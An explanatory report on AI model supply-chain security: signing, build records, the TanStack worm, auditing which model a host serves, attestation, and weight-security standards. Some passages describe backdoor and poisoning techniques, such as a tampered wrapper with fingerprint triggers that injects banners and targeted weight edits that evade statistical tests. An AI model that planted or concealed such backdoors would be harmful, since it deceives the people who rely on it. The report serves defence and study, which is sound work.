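ProjectDiscovery, AISLE, Paxton-Fear and the BadEngram researchers all planted their own backdoors, so their work shows what is possible but not how often it happens. JFrog's 495 models are evidence of hostile files on a public hub, but they don't indicate how many people loaded them. Nguyen and colleagues found no models flagged for backdoors among the 289 whose use they examined most closely. But the scanner that produced those flags looks for hidden changes to a model's structure, so it would probably miss a backdoor learned in training.

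Criminals may not have needed backdoors so far. Hostile code in a model file runs as soon as someone carelessly loads the file, while a backdoor is useful only if the victim gives the model access to something valuable and the trigger then appears in its input. More companies now give models that kind of access, so backdoors are becoming more useful to attackers.

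## What do signatures and build records prove about a model?

A valid digital signature on a model proves that whoever controls a particular key or account approved exactly those files. Customers can use it to detect any change made after signing, including a backdoor too small for tests to find. The signature can't show that the files were harmless when the developer signed them. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of software packages. The packages' records of origin appeared genuine because the attackers had compromised the process that produced them.

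### How signing works

The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the release. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The software then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key that only the developer should hold.

The customer's software repeats the hashing, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature using the developer's public key. It should do this before loading the model, because some older model files can run hostile code as they load.

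Signing the manifest takes almost no time, but hashing a large model takes longer. At one byte per weight, a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second would need about 13 minutes to check DeepSeek's October model, which has 763 billion weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes Model Signing, a specification for this process. It puts the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, so a developer can sign a model in any format without changing it. The developer can sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals that key can sign files in the developer's name until people stop trusting the key.

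Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, or an automated build system proves its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The developer's software signs the manifest and deletes the key. A public log, which people can add to but not edit, records the signature and its time, so a customer can later confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

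Developers can also watch the log for signatures they did not make. This is useful because an intruder who takes over a developer's account can get a genuine certificate in the developer's name, even though Sigstore removes the risk of a stolen key.

Customers also have to specify whose signature they expect. An attacker could alter a Qwen model and sign it with his own account, and software that checks only for a valid signature would accept the altered model.

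Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models are signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that NVIDIA signs models in its NGC catalogue. A program could make a rough count for Hugging Face fairly easily by searching for signatures in the file lists of the about 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all its downloads. The count would miss any signatures that developers publish elsewhere.

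### Build records and bills of materials

A build record describes how a file was made: which source code went in, which system built it and what instructions that system followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software builds, sets three levels for these records:

- At Level 1, a record exists, which helps people find mistakes, but anyone could forge it.
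- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one.
- At Level 3, the service also keeps separate builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing keys away from the code it is building.

These levels suit ordinary software, which a hosted service can often build in minutes. A large model may train for weeks on a cluster that the developer owns or rents, usually with no independent service to record what happened. A signed training record would then prove only that the developer made the claims in it, and a customer would still have to trust that they are true.

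An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. CycloneDX, a widely used format for such lists, has a version for machine learning. The list is most useful after an incident. In March 2026, a company with accurate bills of materials could have searched them for LiteLLM and found the systems that needed attention, including those that included it only as a dependency of other software. But the list contains only what its author knew about and chose to include. A signature on the list proves who approved it, but doesn't prove it is complete.

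### When the developer signs only the weights

Suppose a developer publishes a chat model with its weights, a settings file and a chat template file that formats each conversation. The developer signs a manifest that lists only the weights. An intruder then gets into the developer's hub account and adds a line to the template telling the model to recommend one company's product whenever someone asks about antivirus software.

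A customer downloads the release, and it passes verification because the weights match the manifest and the signature is genuine. The customer's users then receive the intruder's recommendations, even though the model's weights are exactly what the developer published. A stricter check could reject any release containing a file that the manifest doesn't list, but it would also reject this developer's legitimate releases.

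Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a similar attack on fifteen models. Without altering the models, they changed two files around them: a wrapper script that prepares requests and formats answers, and a settings file that the script reads. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two fingerprints in the settings file, one of the marker and one of the wrapper's text. If both fingerprints matched, the wrapper added a banner to the model's answer. Someone reading the settings file would see only two meaningless strings.

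With no defences, the manipulation succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the weights were signed but the wrapper and settings file were not, it still succeeded in 73% to 82%. A signature on the weights can't affect a banner that the wrapper adds afterwards, and Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to differences in how programs displayed, read or filtered the answers. The drop is therefore probably a side effect of the test setup and poor evidence that partial signing helps.

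The experiment also used a secret key to make the marker's fingerprint, and the published files did not include that key. Someone who copied those files would not see the banner unless the key was also on their machine. An attacker could use a simpler trigger that needs no key. A scanner would find that trigger more easily, but the check on the weights would still pass.

Arif and colleagues recommend signing the whole release, including the wrapper and settings, and verifying all of it when the model runs. They argue that this must block the attack because any change to the wrapper would change its hash, but they didn't test it. The argument holds if someone alters a release after the developer has signed it. But in their scenario, the attacker takes a trusted model, adds a tampered wrapper and uploads the bundle. That attacker could sign every file, and the check would reject the bundle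 only if the customer required the original developer's signature.

Arif and colleagues report that whole-release signing is rare on open hubs because people treat templates and settings as files to edit freely. Signing a new version takes little work, since the developer only has to hash the files that changed. A customer who edits a template would also need to sign the edited version, or the check would reject it.

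### When someone compresses a signed model

Even if the developer signed every file, those signatures can't verify the model a user is running if it is a compressed copy. Quantising a model stores its weights in a different form, which gives the compressed file a new hash that the original signature doesn't cover. This affects many users, since people download a compressed copy of DeepSeek's October model far more often than the original.

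The group that compresses a model can sign the result. The signature proves who made the compressed file, but a dishonest group could also sign a backdoored one. To confirm that the file came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could repeat the compression of models in the GGUF format. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler used to build the compression software. In 148 of them, these build details were the only information missing.

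They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher had supplied unusually good information. They could reproduce one of the eight using only what the publisher had disclosed. Two missing details explained most of the failures.

The publisher had not fully described which parts of the model to compress and by how much. The files carried a standard label, but in some the publisher had kept certain parts at higher precision than the standard recipe does.

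The other missing detail was how the software rounds when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. It gets 0 if it rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Such a small difference can change which option compression software chooses when two ways of storing a block of weights are almost equally good.

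With both details supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on an x86 processor, the type made by Intel and AMD, and five on an ARM processor. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the software, whose output also depended on the machine used to build it.

All four types of compression tested gave identical files on both kinds of processor when one setting stopped the software from combining the two arithmetic steps. With that setting, the model did 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that does this compression, did not use the setting by default.

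Many publishers also use a calibration file, which records how much each part of the model matters when it processes sample text. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same model and text, but none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. Compressing the model with the recreated file instead of the original changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, not just a description of how to make it.

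If a customer accepts a file that is almost identical, an attacker could exploit that tolerance. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, normal differences between computers could hide up to about two million small random changes. Random changes may do little harm, but Liu and Tsai also made targeted changes to the numbers that represent a single word. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the changes. The technique worked on two prompts and failed on a third.

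Checking a random sample of the file is also unreliable. If an attacker alters 10 blocks out of a million, recomputing 10,000 randomly chosen blocks gives only about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. The customer would have to recompute about 26% of the file for a 95% chance.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the process: the original weights, the exact recipe, the calibration file, the build settings, and other files such as the chat template. Independent groups would repeat the compression and publish signed results in a public log, which ordinary users could check instead of repeating it themselves. A large project can do something similar: independent rebuilds of more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, give identical files. That took Debian about a decade of engineering, and it's unclear who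 would pay for the same work on models.

The proposal may not work for compression methods that run on graphics processors, where identical results are harder to get. Liu and Tsai suggest relying on hardware attestation for these methods. The proposal also does not protect against a developer who prepares weights that behave normally until someone compresses them. An honest compression would produce the harmful behaviour, and every group that repeated the compression would report a match.

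### Checking the evidence before a model gets in

An organisation can check all this evidence automatically before letting a model into its systems. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an admission gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each model and records why. The developer would supply signed claims about how it trained the model, including the data, code and software versions, and how to use it safely. These claims would include the model's hash, so nobody could reuse them for a different file.

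The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and build records, and scans the files for hostile code. An organisation can add results from running the model in an isolated environment. If evidence is missing, the model normally goes into quarantine, and a person decides what to do next.

Tan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists fixes, such as converting it to a safer format or supplying a signature. The gate blocks the model if it makes unexpected network connections during an isolated trial run.

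Nobody has tested the gate yet. The four-page paper describes a planned evaluation with a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. It would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that flagged every model would score 100%, so the coverage score would mean little without the count of false alarms that Tan and colleagues also plan.

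If few developers supply signed evidence, a strict check for it would quarantine most models. Busy staff might then approve them without much scrutiny. An organisation could avoid some of this by requiring a safe file format for every model, and signatures only where a malicious model could do serious damage, such as in an agent with access to passwords.

### The worm with valid build records

A build record can be genuine even when the build is compromised, as the attack on TanStack in May 2026 showed. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which also reached Mistral. TanStack's account, written by Tanner Linsley and reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, explains how the attackers got in.

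Anyone can propose a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. On 11 May an attacker did so, and an automatic job that measures the software's size ran the attacker's code without waiting for approval. The code saved malware in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the malware stayed in the cache.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer approved an unrelated fix, which started TanStack's real release process. The process loaded the poisoned cache, which started the malware. To publish software, the process uses a short-lived token that proves its identity to npm, the package registry. The malware read this token from the computer's memory and used it to publish malicious versions directly. The same thing happened when a second approved change started the process again.

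The TanStack attack produced 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attackers did not need to steal an npm password. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that they published under TanStack's genuine identity and did not modify its release instructions.

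Snyk reported that the worm obtained valid SLSA records because it had taken over TanStack's legitimate build. Patch Day Alert explained that these records correctly showed the build running in TanStack's own workflow, on the main branch of its code. TanStack's account confirms that the release process was hijacked but doesn't mention SLSA.

A build that an attacker can poison in this way falls short of SLSA's Level 3, which requires that one build can't plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. This attack depended on such entries. A genuine signature on a build record therefore doesn't prove that the build met the standard.

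The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and the normal publishing step never ran. If npm had waited for each run to succeed before accepting its packages, it would have rejected all 84 versions. But TanStack acknowledges that a more careful attacker would have left the tests working.

An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alerts for its own releases. It also couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions, because npm's rules prevent a publisher from removing a package that others depend on. The versions remained available, with valid signatures, until npm's staff removed them. A customer therefore has to check a file's signature and also look for warnings about the file.

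By 12 May the worm had spread to at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026), a summary of security companies' reports. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected. It said in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intruders reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

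### Which attacks would signing stop?

Signing works best against an attacker who can change or replace a file but can't sign as its developer. The table shows how this applies to attacks on models and on the software around them.

| Attack | Would checking signatures and build records stop it? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a model on a download site or in transit | Yes, if the customer knows whose signature to expect and the manifest covers the altered file |
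| Attackers upload bad LiteLLM versions with a stolen password (March 2026) | Yes, if customers require a record from LiteLLM's own release process |
| An attacker takes control of LiteLLM's code repositories (October 2026) | Probably not, because the attacker may be able to run the real release process |
| Malware publishes from inside TanStack's release process (May 2026) | No |
| Poisoned training data plants a backdoor before the developer signs | No |
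| A stranger adds a backdoor to a model and signs it under his own name | No, unless the customer accepts only the original developer's signature |

The March attack on LiteLLM might have succeeded even if customers had required build records. The attackers used a stolen password, an easier route that this requirement would have closed. But they already had code running in LiteLLM's build through the compromised scanner, so they might have tried to publish from inside it instead, as the malware did at TanStack.

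Signatures can also help establish responsibility after an attack. If investigators find a backdoor in a signed model, the developer can't plausibly blame the hub for adding it later. If the backdoor is only in an altered copy, the developer can show that the copy doesn't match the version it signed.

Signatures and build records protect people only when someone checks them. Few programmers seem to add these checks themselves, judging by the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied, so signing would protect many more people if download tools verified models by default.

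## How can a customer check which model a host is running?

A customer can compare the host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. This often costs less than a dollar and usually exposes a switch to a very different model, but it can miss a compressed copy of the right model and can't show whether the host keeps customers' prompts. A signature on the model's files doesn't help, because a customer who pays a host for answers never receives those files. Special hardware can report what it is running and hide the prompts from the host, but the host has to choose to use it.

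### What a host can change

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) described 21 services that sold access to the same open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, through OpenRouter. Two advertised 16-bit weights, ten advertised 8-bit weights, three advertised 4-bit weights, and six gave no figure. Fewer bits make a model cheaper to run, so services selling the same model may have different costs. One of the 21 disclosed that it adds its own instructions to customers' requests.

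A host can go further and replace the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, and a version with further training. The host can also use the substitute for only some requests, such as one in ten. It saves money on those requests, and none of the answers has to look wrong.

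The host can also read the prompts. According to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, running a model requires direct access to its inputs and weights. Whoever controls an ordinary server can therefore copy both without leaving a trace in the answers.

### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer the same prompt differently. A customer therefore has to collect many answers from both the host and a known copy of the model, then check whether the two sets follow the same pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a standard statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*.

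Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the trusted copy gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the host. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

- *H₀*: *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every test prompt and every answer.
- *H₁*: the two probabilities differ somewhere.

The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts to each side and collects about ten answers per prompt. To compare two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where they have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

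*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average match between two of the trusted copy's answers, *B* is the average match between two of the host's, and *C* is the average match between one of each.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two answers match if they are the same word. The trusted copy returns "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, so two of its answers match 50% of the time. The host returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% of the time, so two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An answer from the host matches an answer from the trusted copy 50% of the time. *D* is 0.5 + 0.82 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.32. If the host returned each word as often as the trusted copy does, *D* would be 0.

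With only a few answers, *D* will rarely be exactly 0 even for an honest host. The tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, repeating this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 99% of the shuffled values, the tester rejects *H₀*. This test wrongly accuses an honest host about 1% of the time.

In simulations, the test always caught a swap between models from different families, but it caught some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its copy of one small Llama model differed from Meta's published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

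A failure shows that the answers differ, but not why. A host may have compressed the model, added a hidden watermark to its text or set up the software incorrectly. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication. Together had also disclosed that it used quantisation, so its services may have passed partly because the test can't detect some changes.

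### Newer audits

Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, which makes it harder to catch dishonest ones. They choose a temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may also penalise repeated words or add default instructions. A test has to tolerate these differences to avoid flagging honest hosts, but that tolerance will also let some cheating go undetected.

*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. The auditor runs the genuine model and measures how surprising it finds each of the host's answers. An answer made of words that the model considered unlikely is more surprising. The score is

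*z* = (*s* − *m*) / *d*,

where *s* is the answer's surprise, *m* is the surprise the model would expect from its own writing, and *d* is the usual spread. A change of settings moves nearly all the scores together, so the auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until they average about zero. A substitute's answers tend to stand out individually even after this adjustment.

The auditor then counts the answers with *z* above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an answer from an honest host would exceed 3 about once in 740 times, so 200 answers would usually include none. Real scores don't fit the distribution that well, so the test flags a host only when the count exceeds a limit of five to eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

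The table shows how often the test caught a service that replaced 10% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, using 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same older model on two different services. The large difference on long answers suggests that a service's settings can make a substitution almost as hard to detect as the choice of substitute can.

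Mei and colleagues audited 26 ordinary services, some selling Qwen3.8-27B and the others a Google model, and found a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% at each. They also recalibrated *Model Equality Testing* and another earlier test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and neither caught any 10% substitution. The company adapted those rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be useful. It also relied on the services' own descriptions and a short check of their settings to judge which were honest. If a service was cheating in a way that *API-TAIL* can't detect, the company would have counted that service's pass as a success.

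The worst results come from unofficial resellers of closed models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers to known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services sold "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

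Some of the 11 may be errors. The tool matched one reseller's GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o and another's GPT-5-mini to GPT-5, and a dishonest reseller would have no reason to supply a more expensive model. In a trial with known substitutions, the tool missed 5% of them, while *Model Equality Testing* missed 18.67%.

A swap may not show up in ordinary benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, scored 43% on a set of difficult science questions, against 45% for the real model, though the gap was wider on competition mathematics, at 3% against 14%. A model can also pass an identity check and still perform badly. The tool identified all three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash as the right model, yet the resellers' versions were only about 37% accurate on medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A customer therefore needs to check the model's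 identity and also test it on the kind of work it will do.

### What can escape a test?

Compression is harder to detect than a model swap. Eight of the services that Mei and colleagues examined openly used 4-bit weights. On short answers, the test flagged each of them in fewer than 2% of audits. On long answers, it never flagged the three Qwen services, and it flagged the five that sold the Google model in 2% to 53% of audits.

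A customer's chance of detecting a compressed model depends heavily on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model with the 16-bit original. With an open-ended prompt, 42% of the compressed model's answers looked suspicious, but with a more predictable prompt only 6% did, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms.

If a host compresses a share *ε* of its answers and a fraction *q* of those look suspicious, an auditor needs about

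*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

requests to keep the chance of seeing no telltale answer down to *δ*. For *ε* = 10%, *q* = 42% and *δ* = 5%, that gives 72 requests. But if 5% of honest answers look suspicious too, one suspicious answer proves nothing. An auditor who wanted to limit both wrongful accusations and missed cheating to 5% would need about 500.

A host might also use the substitute model only at busy times, or only for established customers who have stopped checking. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass in one period doesn't show what the service does later. An auditor can make evasion harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from an ordinary account over several weeks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that also estimates what share of requests a reseller is diverting.

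A test can also flag a host that isn't deceiving its customers. *API-TAIL* flagged one service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones, although that service openly adds its own instructions. The customer should ask a flagged host for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

### Developers' own tools

Moonshot built a tool for testing hosts after users reported odd scores from its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the early cases came from wrong settings. Further tests showed widespread differences between other companies' services and Moonshot's own.

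The tool first checks that a host enforces the right settings and then runs tests that expose particular faults. One test uses competition mathematics, because the long answers reveal damage from compression that shorter tests miss. Another checks whether the model calls outside tools correctly. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an earlier version did this by sending Moonshot's prompts to the host and comparing the tool calls with those from the official service.

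A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is too much for most small customers. Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results on a leaderboard, where these customers could look up a host instead.

Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with other hosts. Because most of the tests are public, a host can repeat them and dispute a bad result, but a dishonest host can also recognise the test prompts and run the full model only for those. The tool measures how well a service works, so a substitute model that did equally well would pass. Many customers might not mind that, but it would matter to a hospital that had approved a particular model after a safety review.

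### Hardware that reports what it is running

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many stronger checks need access to the model's internals, which hosts don't give to customers. Hardware attestation can provide reliable evidence from inside the host's machine without giving customers access to it. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can report what is running inside it.

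The company OPAQUE released an open standard based on this idea in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a developer hand encrypted weights to someone else and control which machines can decrypt them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange, which has five steps:

1. The machine asks a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key, for a challenge. This is a value that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old report.
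2. The hardware measures the running software, normally by hashing it.
3. The processor signs a report that ties together the challenge, the measurement and a key for receiving secrets. The graphics processor may have to supply evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them and the freshness of the report, and compares the measurement with what the developer approved.
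5. If everything matches, the broker releases the decryption key in a form that only that software can open. Otherwise it releases nothing.

OPAQUE designed the standard to protect developers, but a customer could use a similar exchange to protect prompts. The customer's software would check the report and then encrypt each prompt so that only the approved program could read it. Someone would still have to examine that program to confirm that it doesn't store the prompts or send them elsewhere.

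The measurement must also cover the weights, because a report on the serving software alone would look the same whichever model the host loaded. Tinfoil, a company that runs models in such environments, therefore fixes and verifies the weights separately from the software, according to its *Model weights* documentation.

The Weight Custody Manifest's public demonstration doesn't show that the protection works on real chips. The broker and the protected program run in the same ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 published checks test the logic of the exchange but skip the graphics processor's cryptographic evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a developer would need to repeat that run on the machines it planned to use.

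Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented such attacks against these chips, and that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. An attacker with that key could sign a false report for an ordinary computer. The broker would accept the report and release the decryption key, and a customer relying on the same kind of report would send prompts to a machine whose owner could read them.

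This matters most when the host owns the machines, because the customer is then relying on hardware held by the company it wants to check. A host that rents servers from a large cloud company can't easily open them up, so attestation is better evidence when the host and the machines' owner are separate companies with no reason to cooperate in an attack.

Hosts would also need a common format for their reports. OPAQUE announced one called TRACE in August 2026, with AMD and Intel among its collaborators. OPAQUE (2026) argues that having the weights and controlling the machines doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified. The company sells products for this purpose, but the argument is sound. A single-author draft on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes signing every answer with the model's version and details of any compression. A dishonest host could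 sign a false label, so the signing key would have to stay inside attested hardware.

### Proving a test result

Attestation could also let a developer prove how a secret model performed on a safety test. The developer would load its encrypted weights into a protected machine, and an outside tester would supply the questions. The machine would sign a report containing the score, a hash of the test and a hash of the weights. The tester would learn the score without seeing the weights. A customer could then compare the hash of the weights with the one in a host's attestation to confirm that the host was running the tested model.

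The report would not show whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions. It also would not show whether the developer had run the test 20 times and published only the best score, unless the tester controlled the number of attempts.

Cryptographic proofs could give similar evidence without relying on a chip to keep its key secret, but they have been very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. At that speed, a test with 1,000 images would take about four weeks. The delay would be much longer for a language model, which makes a separate prediction for each word or part of a word it writes.

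*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing overhead by verifying only a small random sample of a host's computations, and reports that this slowed its test system by less than 1%. If a host cheats on 10% of requests and an auditor verifies 100 chosen at random, the chance of missing all the cheating is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, provided that the host can't predict which requests the auditor will choose. The host still has to cooperate, and a dishonest host will do so only if customers or regulators insist.

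### Models that people host themselves

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to check a host, but it can still expose its prompts by accident. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models, and many people have left their Ollama servers open to anyone on the internet.

Estimates of how many Ollama servers are exposed to the internet vary. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000, nearly a third of them in China. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (May 2026) cites a figure of more than 300,000 from another security company, Cyera.

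Some of these are probably honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* excluded machines running a suspiciously large number of services from an earlier count and found about 10,600 servers. The highest figures may therefore be too high, but the number of exposed servers does seem to be growing. Cisco's security researchers found 1,139 in September 2025 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated the search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the European Union. Part of the increase came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

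A stranger who finds an open server can use its computing power for free. The danger is greater if the model can also operate tools, because an outsider may be able to run code or retrieve data through it. SentinelOne and Censys found that 48% of the servers they counted offered tool use.

A flaw that Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026 made these servers more dangerous to leave open. An attacker could send a malformed model file that made Ollama read past the end of the file into other parts of the computer's memory. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the attack took three requests and no password, and could leak access keys and other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix on 25 February, so anyone who had updated since then was already safe from the flaw when it was disclosed. Limiting the server to the organisation's own network would have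 kept outsiders out even before the fix existed.

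## Which security standards exist, and do they fit small developers?

Small developers can find most of what they need in existing standards, but they have to combine more than one. RAND's security levels give detailed advice on preventing theft of a model's weights, but offer much less to a developer that publishes its weights. ETSI, a European standards body, covers developers of every size but often leaves them to decide how much protection is enough.

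### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. It defined a security level for each group, which is the protection needed to stop that group from stealing a developer's weights. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
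| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once in search of an easy victim | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval of sensitive actions by several people, two independent layers of security |
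| SL4 | State-backed groups on routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while a processor is using them, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

To assign controls to levels, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each group of attackers. A control usually starts at the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. For example, even amateurs can search for outdated software with free tools, so regular updates begin at SL1.

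Only five of the 38 attack methods, such as rebuilding a model from its answers, are specific to AI. The others threaten most technology companies and include stolen passwords, bribery, forgotten copies of files, and armed break-ins. A company aiming for SL3 can set aside eight of the 38 because they are probably feasible only for state-backed attackers. It can't ignore any of the other 30, because strong protection against one method doesn't make up for weak protection against another. For example, securing a server doesn't protect a copy of the weights on an engineer's laptop.

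RAND based the levels mainly on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over the details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The advice is therefore most settled at the levels small developers are likely to use. RAND does not present any of it as a complete standard or a set of compliance rules.

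RAND also limited its scope to theft of the weights, leaving out tampering and misuse. It excluded published models too, since there is no value in guarding a file that anyone can download.

### Protecting methods as well as weights

An open-weight developer still has secrets after a release, including how it trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to cover these techniques and know-how.

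Methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes and can sit on a few servers, but an employee can give away a training technique in one conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for such knowledge to leak, and their main remedy is to limit how many people know the whole of it. They expect the two lowest security levels to add little work, because they are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds measures such as a formal programme for spotting disloyal employees. The top two could restrict researchers' travel and communication, and might need a government's help.

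A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its methods, so an open-weight developer could leave a published model unguarded and still protect its training code. But the framework assumes that a developer protecting its methods also protects the weights of the models that use them, partly because the weights can reveal some of those methods. An open-weight developer has to accept that its published weights can reveal some methods, and choose the controls that protect its accounts, computers and unreleased work.

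### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a frontier lab would have to start preparing now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the labs' own security staff. Its acknowledgements name people from Anthropic and OpenAI but nobody from Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer, although the list was unfinished.

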